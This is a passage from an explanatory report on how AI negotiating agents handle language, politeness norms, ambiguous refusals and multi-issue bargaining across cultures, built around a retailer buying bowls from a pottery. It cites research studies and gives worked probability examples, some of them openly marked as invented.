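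*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a newer benchmark by some of the same researchers, covering 30 languages and 14 games, including those three. The median language other than English cost 31% more to run and scored 10% lower. The best models didn't consistently follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese, which has little text online, compared with 91.8 in English and 74.1 in Romanian. The researchers caution against reading much into small differences because they ran each language only once. The benchmark also includes neither Korean nor any Indian language. The extra cost could still affect bargaining if a principal caps what an agent may spend on reasoning. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, Claude cost 2.22 times as much in Thai as in English and was 5.1 percentage points less accurate.

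Uneven skill across languages plausibly explains the failures in Punjabi and Gujarati, since the models were old and weak. It explains the Korean results less well because the agents closed more deals in Korean, though a less capable seller might also close more deals by giving in too easily.

The remaining explanation is that models have learned different behaviour from texts in different languages. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) suggests this about a game in which players can pay into a shared pot or benefit from the others' payments without paying. Cooperation collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English, perhaps because English prompts evoke stronger norms of fairness, but the paper did not test this.

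Working in another language may change a model's behavior in ways that telling it to act as a native speaker doesn't. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 questions seeking advice about personal conflicts and made them choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing and taking a less direct approach. The models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time when answering in English, 32.3% when told to answer in English as a native speaker of another language, and 28.8% when working in that language. The questions were machine-translated, so changes in meaning may have contributed, but the pattern held when the researchers kept only the closest translations. For the retailer, asking an agent in English to behave like a Korean speaker is therefore no substitute for testing it in Korean.

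Learned patterns seem the most likely explanation for much of the Korean result, but no one has traced the behaviour to training data. Translation is easier to investigate, because a principal can change the language of the instructions and keep everything else the same.

### A check the retailer can run

The retailer can give its agent the bowls case twice, once in English and once in the pottery owner's language, with the same limits of 14 and 13 euros. This requires a scripted seller that behaves identically both times, such as one that offers 8-week delivery at 13 euros and comes down 25 cents with each message, whatever the agent writes. A fluent speaker should check the translations of the mandate and the script. Any difference between the two results then comes from the retailer's agent or the translation.

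For each run, the retailer records the agent's first and last offers for 8-week delivery, whether it reached a deal, and on what terms. The concession is the rise from the first offer to the last. Using both languages for the mandate as well as for the conversation gives four combinations. The average concessions per bowl might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Conversation in English | Conversation in the owner's language |
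| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate in English | €0.60 | €1.10 |
| Mandate in the owner's language | €0.65 | €1.15 |

Translating the mandate raises the concession by only 5 cents, but changing the language of the conversation raises it by 50 cents, or 500 euros on the order, so a better translation of the mandate wouldn't solve the problem. If translating the mandate had caused the large increase instead, the retailer could keep the mandate in English or reword the translation.

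The scripted seller can't soften or harden in response to the agent, and in the Korean experiment the sellers changed more than the buyers. The retailer should therefore run the case again with a second agent negotiating for the pottery, and compare the average gain per attempt. If 50% of runs end in a deal in one language and 75% in the other, the retailer needs about 60 runs in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would still cover only one case, so the retailer should test the agent with other prices and dates before applying the result more widely.

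If the agent still concedes more in one language, the retailer can replace words such as "firm" with numbers, for example by telling it to raise its offer by no more than 20 cents at a time. Numbers probably translate more reliably than adjectives, but the neutral buyers had trouble with their target prices, so the new wording is worth testing too. Automated rewording may also help. Zhang, Zhou and Ergen (2025) found in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* that a program could discover prompts that improved accuracy and consistency across five languages by 5 to 10%, but they did not test bargaining.

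## Interpreting polite refusals, indirect answers and anger

When the pottery's owner answers an offer with "we will look into it", the retailer's agent needs an accurate translation, but it also has to work out why someone might refuse in those words, how likely it is that this owner just did, and how to find out without giving offence.

### Why people soften a refusal

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson gave the best-known explanation in *Politeness* (1987). They compared English with Tamil, from southern India, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and found that speakers of all three soften messages in very similar ways. They argued that people everywhere want approval from others (positive face) and freedom from interference (negative face). Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. The pottery may seem to think little of the retailer if it turns down an order,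 and the retailer limits the pottery owner's freedom by pressing for an answer.

Brown and Levinson expressed the weight of such a threat as a sum:

weight = distance + power + imposition

Distance is how socially remote the two people are, power is how much power the listener has over the speaker, and imposition is how serious the act is in their culture. As the combined weight of these three rises, speakers do more to soften the act. They move from plain words to friendly or apologetic ones, then to hints, and at the extreme they say nothing.

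Suppose we rate each part from 1 to 5. When the pottery refuses a neighbour who buys every year, distance might be 1, power 2 and imposition 2, for a total of 5. When it refuses a large foreign retailer it has never met, distance might be 5, power 4 and imposition still 2, for a total of 11. The theory therefore predicts that the retailer will get vaguer refusals than the neighbour. If the agent studies the owner's old letters to learn what a refusal looks like, it should favour those written to new, distant customers.

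These ratings are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering Power and Distance*, argued that researchers needed to think harder about what "power" and "distance" mean. For example, the retailer is the bigger firm, but a pottery with full kilns may not need its order. It is also unclear how the sum applies to an AI agent. The owner might see no reason to be polite to a machine, or might be polite for the sake of the people who will read the letter later.

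The main objection to the theory is that it takes Western directness as the norm. It assumes that people guard their own freedom and would speak plainly if nobody's face were at risk. Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide argued in the late 1980s that this does not describe Japanese. Matsumoto pointed out that a Japanese speaker has to choose between more and less polite verb forms even to say that today is Saturday, which threatens nobody's face. A standard Japanese greeting literally asks a new acquaintance to "please treat me favourably", which is polite even though it is an imposition. Ide used the term "discernment" for this kind of politeness, in which speakers follow the rules for their position and the occasion without calculating how to soften a particular message.

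In *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, Pizziconi (2003) replied that Japanese speakers also soften awkward remarks, for instance by turning a criticism into a question, and for much the same reasons as English speakers. In her view, cultures differ in what counts as losing face and in how much open attention face needs. She accepted that Brown and Levinson had put too much weight on calculation and too little on fixed norms.

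A small experiment supports her side. Kiyama and colleagues (2012), in *Applicability of Brown and Levinson's Politeness Theory to a Non-Western Culture*, asked 110 Japanese students whether they would agree or disagree with someone in situations such as a dispute over who was to blame for arriving late at a wedding. The situation and the other person's attitude influenced the answers more than that person's age or how well the student knew them. If Ide were right, the content of a situation should hardly affect how Japanese speakers treat each other's face. However, the students chose only between agreeing, disagreeing and not responding, so we can learn little from the experiment about how they would word a refusal.

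A very formal letter may show only how the pottery's owner thinks one should address a new customer, so the retailer's agent shouldn't treat formality as a sign of reluctance. It should look for changes in the owner's letters that follow its own proposals. If every letter is formal but the owner becomes vague only after the agent mentions 4-week delivery, the vagueness is a better sign of reluctance than the formality.

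### How much one vague answer should count

Suppose the agent has proposed delivery in 4 weeks and thinks, before any reply, that there is a 40% chance the pottery will refuse. The owner writes, "We will consider it." The meaning depends on how often people like this owner use the phrase when they are refusing and how often when they aren't. All the figures here are invented:

| | Indirect speakers | Direct speakers |
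| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusers who use the phrase | 60% | 10% |
| Others who use the phrase | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of a refusal, given the phrase | 67% | 18% |

In a hypothetical group of 100 indirect sellers, 40 are refusing. Of those 40, 24 use the phrase, as do 12 of the other 60. If the agent hears the phrase from an indirect seller, the chance that the seller is refusing is therefore 0.67 (24 out of 36). Among 100 direct sellers, 4 refusers and 18 others use the phrase, so the chance is 0.18 (4 out of 22). Hearing the phrase should make the agent more pessimistic about an indirect seller and more hopeful about a direct one.

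If the agent thinks the owner is equally likely to be direct or indirect, it can pool the two groups. Of the 58 sellers who use the phrase, 28 are refusing, so the chance that the owner is refusing is 0.48. The reply is also weak evidence that the owner is indirect, because 36 of the 58 are indirect speakers.

The attractiveness of the offer matters too. If the initial chance of a refusal had been only 20%, the phrase would raise it to 43% for an indirect speaker. A vague answer to a generous offer is therefore probably not a refusal, even from someone who often refuses vaguely.

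### How models handle ritual politeness

The most detailed test of whether language models understand nonliteral speech concerns taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people decline things they would like and make offers they don't expect anyone to accept. For example, a taxi driver may tell a passenger, "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying, and would be misunderstanding the offer if they just said thank you and got out.

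Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built TaarofBench from 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, including gifts, payments and compliments. Each scenario gives the setting, the two people's roles and one person's opening words, and the model replies as the other person. Persian norms call for taarof in 70% of the scenarios. In the rest, it would be out of place. For instance, if an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting, the chief executive could insult them by declining it. Five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply met the expectation, and its judgments matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50.

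The researchers tested five models and three groups of 11 people. The heritage speakers in the table have a family connection to Persian but less experience of its norms.

| | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where taarof is out of place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

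The models did about as well as people who don't know the culture. Even native speakers didn't give the expected answer nearly one time in five, so an agent can't be certain of its interpretation.

Most of the models' mistakes were polite, such as accepting an offer with warm thanks. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were appropriate. A retailer that checked its agent's letters for politeness would miss the problem. Models can also misjudge subtler wording. *T-FIX* (2025), which compared models' explanations with experts' judgements, found that experts agreed with a model about "please" and "thank you" but thought it often gave too much credit for hedges such as "maybe" and "could you", which are common in polite refusals.

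In scenarios where taarof was expected, translating the text into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o's by 33 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 25. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios made little difference to the three models' scores. An agent may therefore gain more from working in the counterpart's language than from being told the counterpart's country, although changing the language can also change the prices it offers.

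Some correct replies were given for bad reasons. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of scenarios with a woman and 30.9% of otherwise identical ones with a man. In one scenario, it declined a woman's offer to pay for dinner, explaining that custom required the man to pay. Taarof calls for resisting such an offer no matter who makes it. If the pottery's owner were a woman, a reply like that could offend her even though the test would count it as correct.

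Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach taarof to Llama 3, which began at 37.2% accuracy on the test scenarios that called for it. Accuracy rose to 57.6% with 12 worked examples in the prompt, 59.0% with training on good replies, and 79.5% with training on pairs of good and bad replies, close to the native speakers' score. Training on pairs also raised accuracy where taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, which suggests the model hadn't simply learned to be ceremonious everywhere, though the gain was only two more correct replies out of 27. The retailer can't easily retrain a model, but it could put a dozen replies from similar sellers in the agent's instructions, each with a note of what it turned out to mean.

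All five models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better, but no one seems to have published a rerun on newer models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still used the original result to show that models fall back on Western directness. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticised TaarofBench for covering one very particular kind of interaction in one culture.

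The benchmark also differs from a negotiating agent's task. Only about 26% of the scenarios require the model to recognise a ritual exchange, the skill the retailer's agent needs most, while about 44% require it to begin one, which the agent doesn't need to do. Each scenario also ends after a single reply, but real taarof can take several. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) describes a guest's refusal of food as a ritual with three rounds, so a model could get the first round right and still give in too early or too late.

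### Learning one counterpart's habits

An agent that orders from the same pottery every season could learn what the pottery owner's answers mean. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (November 2026), Liu, Reichart and Korhonen tested whether models can learn unspoken norms this way. They created 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, a learner model pursued a social goal in conversation with a local character, played by a larger model. The character was supposed to grant the goal only if the learner respected certain local norms, and was not supposed to explain those norms. A judge model then gave the learner 1 for following the norms, 0 for following them partly or −1 for breaking them.

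The researchers compared three ways to help the learner. In the first, the learner reasoned about the situation and its norms before every reply. In the second, it kept notes on the other party's beliefs and desires and updated them every turn. In the third, it reviewed the transcript and its score after the conversation, then wrote down the norms it had inferred for next time.

Waiting until a negotiation ended to update notes worked best, improving the average score of all six learner models. The strongest, Gemma4-E4B, went from 0.13 to 0.34, compared with 0.25 when it updated its notes at every turn and no improvement when it only reasoned. Turn-by-turn notes lowered the scores of the two Llama models. Liu and colleagues suspect that frequent updates amplify noise. If the retailer's agent decided after one curt message that the owner was hostile, it might read hostility into the next message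 too. It would do better to revise its notes once it knows how the negotiation ended.

Part of the improvement came from repeating the same scenarios. When the models used their notes in new scenarios from the same culture, Gemma4-E4B gained 0.12 and Qwen3-8B gained 0.06. The researchers also invented norms that no model could have seen in training, such as showing special respect to children instead of elders. Notes raised Gemma4-E4B's score on these from −0.42 to −0.03, which means that even with notes it broke the norms about as often as it followed them. With only 15 scenarios, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agent could learn a habit unique to one owner.

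A model that wrote down a norm didn't necessarily act on it. The two Gemma models inferred norms about equally accurately, but the smaller one scored 0.16 in conversation with these notes and the larger scored 0.34. The two Qwen models showed no such gap. So the retailer should check the agent's letters as well as its notes.

The whole experiment used simulated agents, the learners were small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody bargained over money. The judge also graded the learners after every conversation, which the pottery won't do for the retailer's agent. The agent will see only whether an offer followed, and if it gives up after every vague answer, it will never learn which ones were sincere. It needs to follow up occasionally to keep its notes accurate.

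The agent should also avoid concluding too much from a few cases. Suppose the pottery has written "we will look into it" three times and meant no each time. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimate, adds one to the number of refusals and two to the number of cases. This puts the chance of another refusal at 4 out of 5, so the agent should still allow a 20% chance that the pottery means it the fourth time.

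### When anger backfires

In February 1994, President Bill Clinton used unusually blunt language to press Japan's prime minister, Morihiro Hosokawa, to open Japanese markets to American goods. Hosokawa urged him to drop the threats and anger, and the talks ended without a deal. In 2010, the researchers Hajo Adam, Aiwa Shirako and William Maddux published three experiments suggesting that anger can contribute to such failures, although one summit isn't enough to show that it did in 1994.

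Earlier studies, mostly of Western participants, had found that people concede more to an angry negotiator, whom they see as tough. In the first of the new experiments, 130 students at an American university imagined selling technical equipment to a client who insisted on a warranty. They all read the same dialogue, except that half saw a version in which the client spoke "in an angry tone" and the client's lines had exclamation marks. Anger made students of European descent more willing to include the warranty and students of East Asian descent less willing.

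The second experiment measured actual concessions. Another 155 students negotiated the sale of mobile phones by computer, including the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract. Each believed the buyer was another student, but the computer made a fixed series of offers. Some buyers added remarks such as "This offer makes me really angry." European American students again conceded more to an angry buyer than to a calm one, while Asian and Asian American students conceded less.

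The third experiment, with 182 students, tested why the groups responded differently to anger. The researchers told some participants that showing anger was acceptable in the study and others that it was unacceptable. Both groups conceded as much as European Americans normally did when anger was acceptable, and as little as Asian and Asian American students normally did when it was not. The participants' view of whether anger was appropriate therefore seems to have mattered more than anything fixed about their background.

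All the participants were students in the United States, and the Asian group combined people from many places, including China, Vietnam and South Korea, so the results may not apply to a pottery owner in any of those places. It also matters who is angry. Adam and Shirako (2013), in *Not all anger is created equal*, found that anger won more cooperation when it came from East Asian negotiators, whom people stereotype as unemotional. It is hard to say which stereotype people would apply to an AI agent, and a counterpart who knows it is a machine may dismiss its anger as a tactic. The retailer's agent has little reason to risk showing anger, since it can reject a price politely but firmly.

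The experiments measured how people react to anger, not what they mean by it. If the pottery's owner sends an angry letter, the agent can reasonably take it more seriously where people rarely show anger to customers, but this is an inference from the findings. The agent should first check that the owner is angry. In one scenario from the taarof study, a host pressed chocolate on a guest, saying, "I won't take no for an answer." The host was being hospitable, but a non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

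### What to do with an ambiguous answer

Because the chance of a refusal is 0.48, the agent should treat both readings as possible. It could record 4-week delivery in its notes as "refused or still under discussion", with the probability and the owner's exact words. Until it knows more, it should avoid any step that makes sense under only one reading, such as telling the retailer that a deal is close or ending the talks.

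It then needs a question that the owner can answer without embarrassment. "Is that a yes or a no?" would demand the very word that the owner may have been avoiding. The agent could write this instead:

> Thank you for considering our order. Four weeks is short notice, and we would understand if your kilns are already full. If another date would be easier, please suggest one. If four weeks suits you, we only need a short note by Friday to confirm. If we don't hear from you by then, we will assume the timing is difficult and look elsewhere for this order, with no hard feelings.

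The message gives the owner a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the retailer, and the owner can refuse by doing nothing. Under its mandate, the agent must consult the retailer when it can't tell whether the pottery has refused, so it should show the retailer this draft before sending it.

Suppose that 70% of sellers who are willing to deliver in 4 weeks would confirm by Friday, and that 20% of unwilling sellers would also confirm, perhaps out of politeness (these figures are invented too). A confirmation would lower the chance of a refusal from 0.48 to 0.21, and silence would raise it to 0.71. Silence might mean only that the owner was busy, so someone at the retailer should phone before placing the order elsewhere.

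The agent should also be careful with generous offers, which may only be polite. If the pottery owner writes "please take the first hundred bowls as our gift", the agent should not deduct 1,100 euros from an 11,000-euro order, or treat the gift as a concession and lower its next offer. It can thank the owner, say that the retailer would prefer to pay for all the bowls, and leave its own offer unchanged. It should count the gift as a concession only if the owner then puts the free bowls on a written order. One polite refusal is enough, because an owner who meant the gift could take offence at a second.

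The agent should not make ritual offers of its own, because the mandate forbids false statements and an owner who didn't know the ritual might accept.

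## Finding a better deal when the other side does not state its priorities

Two negotiators can often increase their joint gain if each gives way on an issue that matters little to itself but a lot to the other. For example, a retailer buying bowls from a pottery can accept later delivery in return for a lower price if waiting costs the retailer 1 euro a bowl and saves the pottery 3. If waiting cost the retailer 4 euros a bowl, later delivery would reduce the joint gain by 1 euro a bowl. The retailer's agent therefore has to find out whether later delivery would save the pottery more than it would cost the retailer.

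The retailer's agent can ask the pottery about its priorities. A direct seller might reply that a later delivery date would save 3 euros a bowl, and the two sides could quickly settle the rest. But the pottery's owner may prefer to hint, or may fear that the retailer will use an honest answer to push down the price. In that case, the agent can try to infer the pottery's priorities from its offers.

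### What two offers reveal

Suppose the owner offers the bowls at 13.50 euros with delivery in 4 weeks. The agent says the price is too high, and the owner then offers 10.50 euros with delivery in 8 weeks.

| Seller's offer | Pottery's gain per bowl | Retailer's gain per bowl | Joint gain per bowl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €13.50, 4 weeks | €1.50 | €0.50 | €2.00 |
| €10.50, 8 weeks | €1.50 | €2.50 | €4.00 |

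The agent can't see the pottery's gains. It sees only that the price fell by 3 euros when the date moved. That drop can have two parts:

price drop = cost of speed to the pottery + gain the pottery gives up

Here both offers leave the pottery 1.50 euros a bowl, so it gives up nothing, and the whole drop in price is the cost of speed. The pottery's limits can't be worked out from the offers, though, because limits of 13 and 10 euros fit these prices as well as 12 and 9 do.

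An agent that tracked only the price would record a 3-euro concession and might conclude that the owner was desperate to sell. It might then ask for 10.50 euros with delivery in 4 weeks, a deal that would lose the pottery 1.50 euros a bowl. If the owner had made the same two offers in the opposite order, the agent would have recorded a 3-euro price increase and might have accused the owner of bad faith.

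The agent can use its mandate alone to choose between the two offers, since under it the second is worth 2 euros a bowl more to the retailer. Inferring the other side's priorities helps the agent decide what to propose next.

This approach can also go wrong. Suppose faster delivery costs the pottery only 50 cents, so the lowest prices it would accept are 9.50 euros for 4 weeks and 9 euros for 8, and the owner gave up the other 2.50 euros to keep a customer. Agreeing to the later date would then be a mistake, because it costs the retailer more than it saves the pottery. Both sides would do better with 4 weeks at 11.25 euros than with 8 weeks at 10.50. The same two prices could also be a bluff, if the owner thought the retailer was in a hurry and added 2.50 euros to the price of fast delivery.

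To check for a concession, the agent can ask what 4-week delivery would cost now. If the owner says 11 euros, speed accounts for only 50 cents of the earlier drop. If the owner still says 13.50, fast delivery may really be expensive, or the owner may be bluffing. The agent could then offer 11.25 euros for 4 weeks. A pottery that needs at least 12 euros would have to decline, while one that needs only 9.50 would earn more than it would from its own 8-week offer. An owner determined to keep up the bluff might also decline, so a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance.

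The estimate doesn't have to be exact. Even if nearly 2 of the 3 euros came from a concession or a bluff, the earlier date would still cost the pottery more than the 1 euro that waiting costs the retailer, so the later date would still be the right one.

### Letting the pottery choose

The agent can also make a pair of offers that are equally good for the retailer and let the owner choose:

| Retailer's gain per bowl | Price for 4 weeks | Price for 8 weeks | Pottery's gain at 4 weeks | Pottery's gain at 8 weeks |
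| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €3.00 | €11.00 | €10.00 | −€1.00 | €1.00 |
| €2.50 | €11.50 | €10.50 | −€0.50 | €1.50 |
| €2.00 | €12.00 | €11.00 | €0.00 | €2.00 |

In every row, the pottery is 2 euros a bowl better off with the later date. An owner who would never admit that slow delivery is cheaper can pick the later date without explaining why. The pairs keep the retailer's two limits secret, as the mandate requires, though a careful owner could work out that waiting costs the retailer 1 euro.

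If the owner declines both offers in a row, the agent can move down to the next row. The psychologist Dean Pruitt observed negotiators who similarly tried several combinations at one level of gain before accepting less. They reached good joint outcomes without learning what the other side wanted.

Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, combined the results of 25 papers on human negotiators, covering 42 samples and 1,728 pairs. Joint gains were higher in pairs that more often made offers covering several issues at once (a correlation of 0.31) and lower in pairs that more often made single-issue offers (−0.23). The link with multi-issue offers was about as strong in non-Western samples as in Western ones, and it remained after the researchers accounted for how openly people shared information.

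A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in joint gains. Some pairs may have made multi-issue offers because they had already found a good trade. Only two of the samples with data on these offers paired people from different cultures. In those two samples, the correlation was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.50, so we don't know whether the method works as well across cultures.

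Making several such offers at once, as in the table, also has mixed results. In one set of experiments that Yao and colleagues review, opening with several packages rather than one shifted the final terms further in the opener's favour but didn't consistently raise joint gains.

### American and Japanese negotiators

The classic studies of negotiation across cultures compared negotiations between compatriots with negotiations between people from different countries. Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, ran 95 simulated negotiations: 47 between Americans, 18 between Japanese people and 30 between an American and a Japanese person. The mixed pairs had lower joint gains than either same-culture group.

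The mixed pairs also understood less about each other's priorities. They more often overlooked the value of compatible issues, where both sides want the same thing. For example, the retailer and the pottery might both prefer a single shipment while each assumes the other wants two. The mixed pairs were worse at using information about priorities even when it was available.

Adair, Okumura and Brett (2001), in *Negotiation behavior when cultures collide*, analyzed transcripts of American and Japanese managers negotiating a task where trades could raise joint gains. In same-culture pairs, the Americans mostly shared information directly, while the Japanese relied more on inferring priorities from the pattern of offers and counteroffers. In mixed pairs, the Japanese moved towards the American style, but joint gains were lower than in same-culture pairs.

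*Culture and Negotiation* (Brett and Crotty, 2007), a review co-written by one of the original researchers, reports that the Americans in the mixed pairs didn't understand the Japanese managers' priorities. The Americans also tried and failed to get the Japanese to discuss how the negotiation should proceed. This suggests that the retailer's agent might also fail if it proposed an explicit procedure of "accept", "decline" or "suggest a change", although the Americans did not offer a ready-made form.

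In 2005, Adair and Brett extended the comparison to 236 pairs and tracked the order of their moves. Of these, 102 pairs came from places where people tend to communicate indirectly (Russia, Japan, Hong Kong and Thailand), and 89 came from places where people tend to be direct (Germany, Israel, Sweden and the United States). The other 45 matched an American with someone from Japan or Hong Kong. The researchers divided each transcript into quarters and counted how often one side answered a move with the same kind of move or a different one.

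The direct pairs exchanged more questions and answers throughout the negotiation. The indirect pairs exchanged more offers in the first three quarters, and the direct pairs caught up in the last quarter. Pairs that began sharing information in the first half, whether through questions or offers, had higher joint gains than pairs that didn't. The mixed pairs asked and answered questions as the direct pairs did, but they struggled to turn what they learned into offers, and their joint gains were lower.

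An agent could make the same mistake if it asked the pottery's owner a question, got an answer about the kilns, and then kept haggling over the price of 4-week delivery. It can guard against this by revising its next offer whenever its estimate of the other side's priorities changes.

The timing of the first offer may matter too. Brett and Crotty describe a study of 20 American and 20 Japanese pairs in which early offers were associated with higher joint gains for the Japanese and lower ones for the Americans. The reverse was true of exchanging information before the first offer. The Japanese seem to have used early offers to gather information, while the Americans used offers to combine information they already had, and an early offer tended to fix their attention on its terms. An agent might therefore open with two packages for a seller who communicates indirectly, and with a question for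 one who communicates directly. But both negotiators in each pair came from the same culture, and a Japanese negotiator might react differently to an early offer from a foreigner or a machine.

### Misunderstanding, low trust or low motivation

Misunderstanding has the most direct support as a cause of the loss in joint gains across cultures, since Brett and Okumura measured it and the later transcripts fit their result. Adopting the other side's tactics doesn't reliably prevent this loss. In *Strategic Adaptation in Intercultural Negotiation* (Ramirez-Marin, Brett and colleagues, 2015), Spaniards and Americans negotiated with each other in Spanish. They adapted strongly to each other's tactics but achieved lower joint gains than American pairs. The Spaniards did better than the Americans in these negotiations, so adaptation can also change who benefits.

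A mixed-culture pair doesn't always do worse than both same-culture groups. In a 1995 experiment with 12 Norwegian pairs, 12 Mexican pairs and 6 mixed pairs, the Norwegians had higher joint gains than the Mexicans, and the mixed pairs did about as well as the Mexicans. Six pairs are very few, but one group's usual way of negotiating might explain a result like this without any misunderstanding between cultures.

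Trust affects whether people are willing to share information. *Culture, Trust, and Negotiation*, which studied Indian and American business students and executives, found that differences in trust helped explain cultural differences in strategy. In *Culture and negotiation strategy*, Adair, Brett and colleagues report that, of five values and norms, only norms for sharing information were directly related to joint gains across six cultures. Both studies concern negotiation between people of the same culture, so they can't show how much low trust contributes in negotiations between cultures.

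Aslani and colleagues studied only same-culture pairs, in a face-to-face simulation about starting a new business relationship. Negotiators in China and Qatar used more competitive strategies than those in the United States, although many researchers had expected norms of harmony to make East Asian negotiations cooperative. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a courteous Chinese counterpart will readily reveal their priorities or give way.

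Negotiators with low trust can still reach a good deal. In a study of 96 Chinese senior managers, Yao and colleagues found that people with low trust made more multi-issue offers than people with high trust. Those who used such offers and tended to consider the issues as a whole understood the possible trades more accurately and reached higher joint gains. A further experiment that deliberately varied trust also supported the idea that low trust leads to more multi-issue offers, and through them to better understanding and higher joint gains. The pottery's owner may therefore be willing to choose between two packages even if they don't trust the retailer enough to answer a question.

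The evidence on motivation comes mainly from *The culturally intelligent negotiator* (Imai and Gelfand, 2010). The study paired American students of Western European descent with students from China, Japan or Korea who had lived in the United States for less than five years. Each pair had 20 minutes to agree on five issues for a market that a grocer and a wine seller would share, including the renovation costs and the opening date. The 62 pairs in the final analysis earned a combined average of 1,338 points per pair (standard deviation 105).

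At least a week earlier, the students had completed a questionnaire on cultural intelligence, the ability to adapt to people from other cultures. Its 20 statements included "I enjoy interacting with people from different cultures." Pairs with higher scores more often followed one kind of informative move with another, such as answering a package offer with a statement of priorities. Interest and confidence in dealing with other cultures mattered most for these exchanges, while knowledge of those cultures had no clear effect. Pairs that made more of these exchanges also had higher joint gains. The lower score in each pair mattered more than the higher one, so one skilled negotiator may not make up for an unwilling one.

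However, the questionnaire scores had almost no direct relationship with joint gains (a correlation of −0.04). Scores on a short test of verbal and mathematical ability had a correlation of 0.30 with joint gains, although pairs with higher scores did not make more of the exchanges. Imai and Gelfand speculate that the students with higher scores analysed the task better or learned from trial and error. If so, this could help a software agent, which can calculate well even if it does not understand another culture.

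Motivation could also reduce joint gains by changing what people aim for. In a 1998 study by Tinsley and Pillutla, American negotiators took an instruction to cooperate as a reason to seek joint gains, while Hong Kong Chinese negotiators took it as a reason to seek equality. A deal at 13 euros with 4-week delivery gives each firm 1,000 euros, so people who wanted only equality might stop there and miss the other 2,000 euros.

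Misunderstanding therefore seems the most likely cause of much of the loss, with trust and motivation affecting how hard people work to overcome it. None of these experiments varied all three separately in mixed pairs, so the size of each effect is unknown. They all tested people bargaining with people, and an agent may differ in all three respects. It won't get anxious or tired of comparing offers, but its counterpart may trust it less.

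### An agent that decides whether to ask

Some of the researchers who ran the human studies also helped build software based on them. In *Identifying Culture and Leveraging Cultural Differences for Negotiation Agents*, Ziebart, Dudik and colleagues (2012) used transcripts of multi-issue negotiations to try to identify the negotiators' cultures and predict how outcomes would differ by culture. Most earlier negotiating programs could only exchange offers, but in a related project several of the same people designed an agent that could also seek and give information.

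They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the decision-maker can't see everything that matters. For the bowls, the hidden fact could be whether speed costs the pottery 3 euros or 50 cents. The agent starts with a probability for each possibility and updates it after every message from the owner, as it would the chance that a vague answer is a refusal. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, including rewards from later choices that the action makes possible. Asking a question earns nothing immediately, but it can be the best action if the answer is likely to lead to a better offer.

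The agent accounts for culture in the probabilities it assigns to what happens after each move. A question may lead one negotiator to state their priorities and another to make a counteroffer. The researchers showed that they could estimate these probabilities from transcripts of people negotiating. That solved a difficult part of building the agent, but it didn't show that the agent would find better deals than one that ignored culture.

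The retailer's decision gives a small example. The two sides have nearly settled on 13 euros and 4 weeks, which is worth 1,000 euros to the retailer. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that speed is expensive for the pottery. If it finds this out, it expects to agree on 11 euros and 8 weeks instead, worth 2,000. Assume that a question would bring out the truth 90% of the time with a direct seller and 30% with an indirect one, that a pair of package offers would do so 50% and 80% of the time, and that either move costs 50 euros in delay. All these figures are invented. The retailer's expected gains are:

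| Agent's next move | Direct seller | Indirect seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the 4-week deal | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Ask about the date | €1,400 | €1,100 |
| Offer two packages | €1,200 | €1,350 |

If the owner has already answered one proposal with "we will consider it", the agent might put the chance that the owner is indirect at 62%, as in the earlier example. Offering two packages would then be worth about 1,290 euros on average, compared with about 1,210 for asking. Both are better than accepting at once, even if the agent has misjudged the owner's style.

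The calculation depends on accurate probabilities, and a small retailer won't have hundreds of transcripts from potteries to estimate them. Newer software can extract more from each conversation. Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, proposed a program that ranks the other side's priorities from part of a dialogue, during the negotiation. A language model can attempt this without special training, but the agents that routinely missed profitable trade-offs in simulated markets were also language models. To make such misses less likely, the retailer can have its agent record the price and date of every offer together, with the retailer's gain beside them, and try at least one 8-week package before it accepts a 4-week deal.

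## Making offers when ideas of a fair split differ

Once the retailer's agent has found that 8-week delivery is worth more to the two firms together, it still has to agree on a price between 9 and 13 euros a bowl. The retailer favours an even split of the 4,000-euro gain, and the pottery favours a split by need. Other people judge a split by what each side contributed, or go by the usual price of similar goods. Applied to the bowls, these rules could lead to very different prices:

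| Rule | One way to apply it | Price per bowl | Retailer's gain | Pottery's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | Halve the gain | €11.00 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
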